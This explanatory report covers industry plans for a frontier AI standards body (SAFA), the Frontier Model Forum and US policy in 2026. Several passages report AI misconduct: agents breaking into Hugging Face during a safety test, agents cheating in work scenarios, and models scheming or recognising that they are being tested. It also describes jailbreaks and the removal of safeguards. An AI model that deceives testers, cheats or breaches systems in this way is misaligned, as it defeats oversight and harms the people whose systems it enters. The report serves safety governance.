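# Industry coalitions to test frontier AI models and shape a US federal AI framework

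## What is an industry coalition for testing AI models?

An industry coalition for testing AI models is a body that competing developers set up to agree on how to check their most capable systems for dangers. It may also run the checks or enforce the results. Some coalitions only share good practice, while others could in principle keep a model off the market. The idea gained prominence in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with its rivals Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Press reports gave its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). All three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an older and weaker body.

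### Frontier models and the tests on them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The exact definition matters because it determines which companies a law or agreement covers.

Lawmakers have defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Luís Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, puts the threshold in EU law at 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps, and the threshold in California and New York at 10^26, ten times higher. This rule is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the figure before anyone has tested the model. But computing power is a rough proxy for capability, and because the thresholds are fixed, a model can still count as a frontier model long after better ones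 have overtaken it.

The Frontier Model Forum instead defines frontier models by comparing them with other models. Under the definition in its statement *Our mission*, a general-purpose model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A developer some months behind the leader can still qualify, and the Forum chose this broad definition so that more companies could contribute. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a standards body choose benchmarks, set thresholds on them and keep revising both. That method tracks capability most directly, but it gives whoever controls the body a say over which rivals fall under its rules.

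A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters a developer uses to try to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A good result on one of these kinds of test is weak evidence of how the model will do on the others. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from several kinds of test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its chemical-weapons test, testers attack a model's safeguards, and the score is the chance that they break through in one attempt, which was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Another test measures how often AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Neither test measures how much a model knows about chemistry.

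The Virology Capabilities Test is an example of a dangerous-capability test. The biosecurity group SecureBio built it to find out whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the test has 322 questions about practical troubleshooting in virus research and includes original micrographs and photographs. Troubleshooting is a sensible thing to test because the skill is harder to acquire than textbook facts. A high score suggests that a model can give advice that would otherwise require an experienced virologist, but it doesn't show whether a novice could act on that advice. Researchers investigate that with "uplift studies", which measure how much people's own performance improves when they can use the model.

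Companies use documents called frontier AI frameworks to connect test results to decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) outlines a procedure in which the developer lists the severe risks it is worried about, sets a capability threshold for each, and then tests the model. If the model has reached a threshold at which it could enable serious harm, the developer adds safeguards before deployment. The company that wants to sell the model therefore also chooses the thresholds and judges the results. Proposals for a coalition are mostly about who else should take part in these steps, especially in pre-release testing, in which people outside the product team evaluate a model before the public can use it.

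### Four kinds of body

The table lists four kinds of body that could do this work, from weakest to strongest. It shows the usual pattern, but real organisations often mix the types.

| Kind of body | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who tests | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association that shares practice | Member companies, as advice | Member companies | Each company, or outsiders it hires | Nobody |
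| Standards body | Expert committees, often with many industry members | Members, sponsors or a government | Anyone who adopts the method | Nobody, unless a law or contract demands the standard |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The body itself, often with a public agency's approval | The companies it regulates | The body's own examiners, or assessors it approves | The body, through fines, suspension or expulsion |
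| Government regulator | The legislature and the agency | Taxpayers, sometimes with industry fees | The agency, or assessors it approves | The agency and the courts |

An association leaves every decision with the individual company, and a member that ignores its advice risks embarrassment at most.

Standards bodies help make test results comparable between laboratories. An early example is the version 0.5 benchmark that MLCommons, an engineering consortium, describes in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. It covers jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. MLCommons cannot make laboratories run the benchmark. A standard gains force when someone with power, such as a legislature or a large customer, refers to it. The company frameworks may be developing into a formal standard, since INCITS, a US committee for information-technology standards,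 is drafting one on managing the risks specific to frontier AI.

A self-regulatory organisation can discipline its members, but it works only if they lose something by leaving. AI executives cite FINRA as the model. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) describes FINRA as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. SAFA's planners, by contrast, intend to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

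Under a government regulator, companies have to take part. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. The agency would require testing and auditing of frontier models and could block or reverse a release. The United States has no such agency for AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, but by agreement with their developers.

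The heads of the three laboratories favor different bodies, according to Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei wants a regulator, Hassabis wants a FINRA-style body, and Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis's plan also changes type over time. It begins with voluntary reviews up to 30 days before release, which a standards body could handle, and may end with a test that models must pass to reach the market.

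### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the existing example of an association that shares practices. According to its *Publications* page, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members in June 2026 in testimony to a US House subcommittee, which the Forum published as *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). When the Forum released a new framework that November, it printed endorsements from all of the six except Meta, though this is not evidence that Meta has left.

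The Forum is a non-profit in the US tax category for business associations. Its members fund it through fees and fill its board. The annual report lists one board member from each company, and four of the six hold posts in policy or global affairs. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about half a million dollars per member. That is enough to run a secretariat, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of testing every new frontier model.

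To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that they carry risks, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to three years of funding. The criteria include no penalty for a member that later lowers its standards.

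The Forum mainly produces guidance. By the end of July 2026, it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects ranging from the meaning of "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its flaws) to the level of biological capability at which a model needs closer scrutiny. The 2026 briefs cover topics including the security of AI agents and how to test for weapons-related risks in several languages. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its founding companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The projects it supported include SecureBio's virology test.

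The Forum's newest work, released in November 2026, is closer to a technical standard. It is version 1.0 of a scheme for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Bruno Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum explains in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* that companies without a common scale may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their time patching a minor one while a serious one stays open. The scale is meant to make ratings consistent, but the Forum has not yet established whether different assessors would reach similar ones. It says it will test this, and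 it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

Members also exchange information that they keep from the public. All of them signed an agreement in March 2025, which *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary. It covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and "capabilities of concern", for instance in biological weapons or offensive hacking. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that companies had shared such material, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum planned to try the exchange with developers outside its membership. The update gives no count of the items exchanged and no example of a danger the exchange averted, so outsiders cannot verify how useful it is. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a collection of working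 jailbreaks would be dangerous.

The Forum's mandates are to identify good practice and support standards, advance the science, and make it easier to share information. It has no mandate to test a member's model before release or to stop the release. Any discipline would have to come from a board on which the offending company sits. Members therefore decide for themselves what to do with the Forum's guidance, and the results are uneven. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that company frameworks, including those of four Forum members, have "weak teeth". It said the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides.

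### Why competitors would act together

The most obvious reason to form a coalition is to share costs. SiliconANGLE notes that testing an advanced model takes a lot of hardware. Under the Hassabis plan it describes, private companies would supply most of the infrastructure and technical talent. Writing good tests is also slow, so it makes little sense for every company to do it separately. SecureBio wrote its virology questions once, and safety teams, regulators and academics can now all use them.

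Someone who finds a jailbreak for one company's model will probably try it on others, but each developer sees only the misuse that passes through its own systems. Meserole told the subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents in cyber operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that pooling reports can supply insights a single company may lack, and calls for clearer legal protection for those who share. One reason for caution is antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may arrange among themselves, and Meserole asked for guidance on what it permits.

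A harder problem is that a careful company can fall behind its competitors. If a developer holds back a model for two months because of a worrying test result, customers may move to a rival that tested less thoroughly, and the public ends up no safer. Each company then has a reason to keep going even if all of them would rather slow down together. A shared rule removes this disadvantage, provided that the important competitors accept and follow it. Hassabis made a version of this argument. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), he warned that a commercial and geopolitical race was making the risks worse, and suggested that the new body could coordinate a slowdown if tests uncovered major risks.

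*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that predates the current plans, examined how developers could stop work together once one of them found a sufficiently dangerous capability. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause in that situation. The survey shows a strong consensus about what companies should do, but it is weaker evidence of what a company would do if pausing meant giving up its lead. A developer outside the agreement would also gain from everyone else's pause.

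The last motive is influence over the law. Hassabis expects that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the voluntary review has been shown to work, and the companies that designed the review would then have written much of the first draft. The government has so far left them room to do this. On 30 September 2026, Joe Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the government would stay with self-regulation after Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Nvidia and xAI were not among the Forum's members in June. The Forum would in any case be poorly suited to seeking a particular law because it has a policy against lobbying, although it does answer official requests for comment and filed five responses between September 2024 and March 2026.

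## Who is forming the coalition, and how far has it got?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are forming the coalition, though only OpenAI is known to have confirmed the joint work on the record. The government's planned role shrank between June and September 2026. The heads of the three laboratories first asked world leaders for an international coalition. Hassabis then proposed an industry-funded American body that would work with Washington, and by late September the companies were planning to go ahead on their own. No launch was known by early December.

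### June: a coalition of governments

On 17 June, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, Amodei and Hassabis addressed heads of state at a closed-door lunch. Altman and about a dozen other technology executives also attended. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) describes a proposal for a US-led coalition that would set rules and standards for AI and exclude China. The article relies largely on an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC. Amodei wanted the coalition's members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, and to tackle the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

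Altman's contribution is the best documented because OpenAI briefed reporters on it. He called for an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards, impartially analyze capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. He also said that democratic institutions and society as a whole, not just companies, should shape the technology. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role, but he declined to comment publicly.

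It was an awkward time to ask other countries to follow Washington, because days earlier the Trump administration had cited national security to make Anthropic shut off international access to Mythos and Fable, its most powerful new models. Europe and Canada were already trying to reduce their dependence on American technology, and the shutdown gave them reason to worry about a US "kill switch". PYMNTS compared the proposed coalition to a NATO for AI. The comparison fits because the members would have been states and the agenda included trade and security as well as testing. The idea of a body run by the companies themselves came later.

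### July: Hassabis's essay

The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) that Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July. He wanted a US-led, FINRA-style body instead of a new federal agency, and expected industry to provide most of the funding.

Several prominent people in the industry praised the essay. Martin Peers of The Information listed Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Block's co-founder Jack Dorsey, and the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya. Most called it "thoughtful", while Nadella called it "important". Peers said such praise would not get the industry far.

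He had a point, because such praise doesn't commit anyone to fund the body or submit a model to it. The endorsers were also responding to a plan for a group that would work with government, whereas the body the three companies later planned would have no government oversight. Nadella's approval in July is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft supports the later body.

### Incidents and resignations

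Events over the summer made the subject more urgent. In early August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that this came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, during a safety test. The break-in showed that testing a capable agent can itself do damage.

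Warnings from former employees followed in September. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", The Straits Times reported. On 14 September Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out. Between them, the two men had worked at all three companies that were by then discussing a standards body. Their warnings don't establish how large the danger is, but they made it harder for the companies to dismiss the concern as uninformed.

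### The executive order that stalled

The three companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator for AI and drafted an executive order, which a president can issue without a vote in Congress, but the draft stalled.

According to 李, the process stopped after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it publicly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both accounts trace back to The Information, and they are compatible, since opposition from two powerful executives could have cost the draft its support among officials. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, adds that Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump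 against the idea, though it is uncertain how much this influenced him. An executive order also needs the president's signature, and by mid-September Trump was publicly calling fears about AI a hoax.

According to 李's summary, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government intervened further. Congress was making little progress ahead of the November midterm elections, and the House was about to leave Washington until after the vote.

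On this account, the companies asked for public supervision and failed to get it. If so, the private body's lack of a public supervisor is weaker evidence that they want to escape regulation. However, the account comes from unnamed people and is flattering to the companies. It is also unclear from the account how much power they wanted the government to have.

### September: the plan becomes public

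The companies were already talking when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He urged the industry to slow development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the potential threats, and to coordinate on testing and auditing. Altman, Hassabis and xAI founder Elon Musk supported his call for a slower pace.

The private talks started before the essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, although the essay made them look like a response to it. CNN also reported the talks on 14 September, citing its own sources, and traced them to Hassabis's July essay.

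Trump attacked the push for a slowdown in a series of social media posts the same day. Huang criticised the warnings at a conference in Los Angeles, where Trump telephoned him while he was on stage.

OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg reprint, reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent for rivals cooperating on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

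OpenAI continued to seek common rules through government action as well as through the industry body. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the company would slow down, and he called for national and international standards for frontier AI. A day earlier, 21 countries and the European Union had called for international oversight. OpenAI also asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves.

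The Information published the most detailed account of the plan on 24 September. It reported that the coalition was tentatively named SAFA and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA's reported plan has four main functions. The first is to support outside testing of models before deployment, which is a smaller job than running the tests. For example, SAFA could write common methods and leave the testing to a third-party assessor, an outside organisation that tests models or audits safety practices.

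SAFA would also set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. Common rules could make incidents comparable across companies, provided the companies report them honestly. It is unclear whether the reports would go to the public, the government or only SAFA.

SAFA would also turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards of practice. A promise to test a model thoroughly, for instance, means little until someone specifies which tests the company must run and when. This could make existing promises easier to check even if SAFA never asked for new ones.

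Finally, SAFA would set qualifications for independent auditors and the organisations they work for. Accrediting them would give it some influence over who inspects the laboratories. The benefit would depend on how strict the criteria are, because loose ones could lend credibility to undemanding audits.

The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* that the standards would be voluntary. Stan noted that nobody had said what enforcement powers SAFA would have. As reported, SAFA therefore looks more like a standards body than a self-regulatory organisation, so the comparison with FINRA is only partly apt.

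### What the planners had not decided

The biggest open question was whether SAFA should run safety and capability tests itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, already does some of this work. Some members of the working group thought CAISI might not have enough resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and some wanted to add to the tests it already runs. The group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work or avoid duplicating it. Whether SAFA runs tests would affect its size and cost, because it would need its own computing power and specialist staff to do so.

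SAFA would also choose the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but its planners had not settled who could join or on what terms. Some people in the industry therefore feared that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open-source models, while giving them little chance to help write the standards.

The group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The names under discussion for the senior posts included:

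- Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm a16z who was a senior White House adviser on AI policy from January 2025 to June 2026;
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden;
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state;
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist.

The three companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about the chief executive's job. He would bring recent experience of the administration SAFA will have to deal with. The full list suggests the planners wanted someone with standing in Washington, from either party.

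The group had considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for scientific adviser. Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that researches and evaluates AI models. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both would bring technical expertise, but also possible conflicts of interest. Barnes could be advising on the qualifications for organisations like her own, and Christiano's board seat ties him to one of the developers that SAFA would cover. The people who supplied the names cautioned that the group had not formally approached everyone on the list and that some candidates might no longer be under consideration.

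### What the companies have confirmed

Most of what is known about SAFA comes from a single article in The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. Stan said that her publication, The Next Web, had not independently verified it. The Chinese-language accounts repeat much of the same material, so they add little confirmation. The existence of the talks is better supported, because OpenAI has acknowledged the joint work and CNN had its own sources.

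| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working together on a standards body | OpenAI on the record, plus unnamed sources at CNN and The Information |
| The idea came from Hassabis's proposal | OpenAI on the record |
| The companies first sought federal oversight, and a draft order stalled | Unnamed sources |
| The body's tentative name is SAFA, with a launch by early 2027 | Unnamed sources |
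| SAFA would have the four functions described above | Unnamed sources |
| The companies have approached Krishnan | Second-hand report, unnamed sources |

OpenAI's confirmation, which came nine days before the report that named SAFA, shows that the companies were cooperating but doesn't cover the details that appeared later.

### Where each company stands

OpenAI has committed the most openly of the three. Altman praised Hassabis's proposal in July, and Lehane confirmed the joint work in September. Altman has also consistently called in public for something broader than an American industry body, including in his proposal for a forum at the G7 lunch and his appeal at the United Nations.

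The idea came from Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, but his proposal doesn't establish that Google itself has committed to submitting models for testing. He also proposed a body that would work with government, so SAFA would be a reduced version of his plan.

Anthropic's Amodei has called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, which is close to what SAFA would do, but he has also argued for a government agency that could block a model's release. He may see an industry body as a first step towards such an agency or as a second choice. When he visited the White House on 29 September, he said the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

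Microsoft has expressed support, most clearly in Nadella's praise in July, but is not publicly known to have joined. Its absence from the reported group is notable because it helped to found the Frontier Model Forum with the same three developers. There is no public explanation for the absence, and Microsoft could still join because the membership rules are undecided.

xAI's position is less clear. Musk backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, which is a different thing from agreeing to let a body founded by three competitors set standards for xAI's models. He has made no known commitment to join.

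Meta is the most important opponent among the frontier developers. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body and had publicly questioned the need for new AI regulation. But at the White House, he said that technology companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and he stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This suggests that he objects more to a new regulatory structure than to auditing.

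The people familiar with SAFA did not expect its first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, although its standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Meta's competitors could therefore write standards that Meta might later face. But a voluntary body probably could not apply those standards to a company that refused to take part.

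Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train their models, called the warnings irresponsible. He said the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". His argument is about how great the danger is, and it mostly doesn't address how a standards body should be designed. Someone could reject predictions of extinction and still want common tests for hacking ability. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the dispute, since slower development could reduce demand for its chips, but that doesn't make Huang wrong about the evidence.

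Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, attended the G7 lunch in June. By September his tone had changed, and he was accusing the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Smaller developers may welcome common standards but still object to three larger rivals writing them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published a voluntary agreement. Its six signatories included the companies planning SAFA and the plan's two best-known opponents, Meta and Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

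The accord sets out four voluntary steps, including strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

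The accord overlaps with SAFA but doesn't replace it. The accord commits each company to hiring an outside auditor, whereas SAFA would set required qualifications for all the companies' auditors. If the six companies hire auditors as promised, they will need to show that those auditors are competent and independent, and SAFA's accreditation could help them do so. But Meta and Nvidia might not accept qualifications set by a body that their chief executives had resisted. The accord also lets all six companies say they are already under review, which could reduce the pressure to create SAFA at all.

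Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise, and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal task force he called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

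The task force is supposed to consult AI companies, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI and protect the interests of Americans. The task force gives the three companies an official group to deal with, but coordinating federal policy is different from supervising an industry standards body.

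### The position in early December

Clayton's task force was still shaping the government's relationship with developers in late October, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on an outside group's plan to give Washington more information about how AI is used to build new models. The federal arrangements SAFA would have to fit into were therefore unsettled a month after the accord.

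As far as is known, nobody has publicly announced since the start of October that SAFA has launched, appointed a chief executive, gained a member or changed its name, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a joint proposal for a federal framework. The plan appears to have changed little since The Information reported on it on 24 September, when three companies were in the working group and most of the important decisions had yet to be made.

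The companies had not yet missed their target of the end of 2026 or early 2027, so the silence doesn't show that they have given up. But a body can open with a name, a chief executive and a website long before it is ready to assess a model. To begin the work described in September, SAFA would also need members that have accepted its terms, a rule for deciding which models it covers, and an agreement on who runs the tests.

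## What would joint testing of a model involve?

SAFA's planners have not published a test procedure, so the best guide to joint testing is the one Hassabis outlined in his July essay. The standards body he proposed would first decide whether a new model counts as frontier, then review it before release, and later help to deal with serious flaws that emerged in use. His brief outline doesn't specify how much access testers would have to the model and the company, which largely determines what they can find.

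### Deciding whether the model counts

A new model that reached the body's benchmark thresholds would be called "Frontier-class" and its developer a "Frontier Lab". The rule could apply to models from any country, whether open or closed. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which would spare most startups and universities.

This step requires the least access. A tester only has to send questions to the finished product, or something close to it, and score the answers. The developer reveals little except that the model exists and how capable it is.

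Hassabis doesn't say who would run the benchmarks before a model enters the review. A developer that ran them itself could lower the score by giving the model few tools or little time to reason. Hassabis expects the Frontier Lab label to carry prestige, so developers would want to earn it. That is plausible while the review is voluntary, but less so if the label also means that a failed test can keep a product off the US market.

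### Submission up to 30 days before release

For a release on 1 March, the developer would submit the model no earlier than 30 January. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so submitting it on 26 February would also comply with the proposal as written.

A few days may not be enough to test a model, because a rushed test can make it look less capable than it is. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that the non-profit evaluator METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 than it had for an earlier model. METR expected that more work on drawing out o3's abilities would have produced higher scores.

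If testing starts early, the developer may still be changing the model. OpenAI has supported outside tests on early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, since GPT-4. Testers who examine a checkpoint need some assurance that the released version behaves the same way.

"Sharing" a model can also mean very different things. The table lists five kinds of access, which a developer can grant separately or together.

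| What the tester gets | What the tester can find | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product | How the model and its safeguards respond to an ordinary user | The model's abilities and the launch plans |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | A system that will help with dangerous requests |
| The model's internal reasoning | Whether the model suspects a test or considers deceiving someone | Text that a rival could use to train its own model |
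| The weights, the numbers a model learns in training | What further training could bring out, and how the model works internally | The entire model, if someone steals the copy |
| Staff and documents | How the company trains, monitors and uses the model | Training methods, computing budgets and research plans |

Testers don't necessarily need their own copy of the weights. They can run experiments on the developer's machines, which reduces the risk of theft but leaves the testers dependent on the company's equipment and permission. Testers face attacks too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A tester holding several companies' unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

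### Testing for cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities

Hassabis wants rigorous tests of cyber capabilities, biological threats and other high-risk areas. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security.

For the cyber and biological tests, the testers would need the model both with and without its safeguards. If the finished product refuses a request to plan an attack on a power company, the testers learn that the safeguards stopped that request, but not whether the model could have planned the attack. Testing the version without safeguards would show whether it could, and comparing the two versions would indicate how much depends on the safeguards working.

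An open-weight model needs a tougher test, because anyone who downloads it can train the safeguards away. The testers would want to try this themselves, using the weights or a service that lets them train the model further, because the version without safeguards is the better guide to what the public is getting.

Deception is harder to test because a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. Testers can't distinguish this from honesty by behaviour alone, so they want to read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about the nature of the scenario they were in as training went on. A 2025 study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, relied heavily on models' chains of thought, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour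 in frontier AI models*.

OpenAI's partner in that study was Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception and still does this work before releases. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 that covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with pre-release checkpoints.

In Hassabis's procedure, the agent tests would check for deception and for attempts to bypass safety guardrails. They would also check whether the developer watermarks AI-generated images and whether the model's reasoning is in a form that people can read. Readable reasoning matters for later tests because testers gain little from access to reasoning they cannot understand. Even readable reasoning may not accurately show why a model acted, so testers would need to interpret the results carefully.

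### Held-out questions

If a developer knows the test questions, it can train the model to answer them without making it safer or more capable in general. This is called overfitting, and a held-out test guards against it by keeping the questions from the developer.

Hassabis would start without this protection. The body would first write its tests in consultation with the frontier laboratories, which have much of the expertise, so the hypothetical model might face questions that the companies being tested helped to write. The body would develop its own held-out tests once it had the technical capacity. It would update the evaluations "perhaps quarterly to start" and replace benchmarks that were outdated or on which most models already scored near the top.

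Renewing the test every quarter makes memorised answers less useful, but it also makes scores harder to compare. If one model is tested in February and a rival is tested on a new version in May, a difference in their scores could come from the questions. The body could also run the new version on the first model, though this would require more computing.

The questions are hard to keep secret from the developer. When testers use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record every question they send. Moving the model to the testers' servers protects the questions but exposes the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and specialised hardware as possible ways to protect both. A simpler option is a contract that forbids the developer from reading the records or training on them, but then the testers have to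 trust the developer to comply.

### What happens when testers find a problem

Suppose that on 10 February, 19 days before the planned release, the testers find a jailbreak that gets the model to give serious help with cyberattacks. The developer could strengthen its filters and give the testers the revised product to attack again. If the testers had instead found that the model deceives its users, the developer might need to retrain it. To find the cause, the testers would need to see training records and talk to the staff who built the model, which would reveal far more about the company's methods than the jailbreak test did.

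As long as the review was voluntary, the developer could also release the model unchanged. In the later stage, a model would have to pass, but Hassabis doesn't define a pass, set a time limit for retesting or say how a developer could appeal. Those details would matter because a month's delay can be expensive and a weak pass mark would let almost everything through.

The coordinated slowdown that he also allows for could affect companies whose own models had passed.

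### Duties after release

After 1 March, the developer would have to work with the body on any critical vulnerabilities discovered. A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond by changing the filters or withdrawing the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so it has to rely more on the test before release.

Testers can confirm a reported jailbreak with access to just the finished product. To work out why an agent did something harmful, they may need to interview staff and see records of the agent's actions and reasoning, some of which could contain customers' data. In July 2026 METR set out the questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might require. Hassabis's proposal has no schedule for retesting models already on the market, although the quarterly updates would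 give the body new tests to run on them.

### Who should run the tests?

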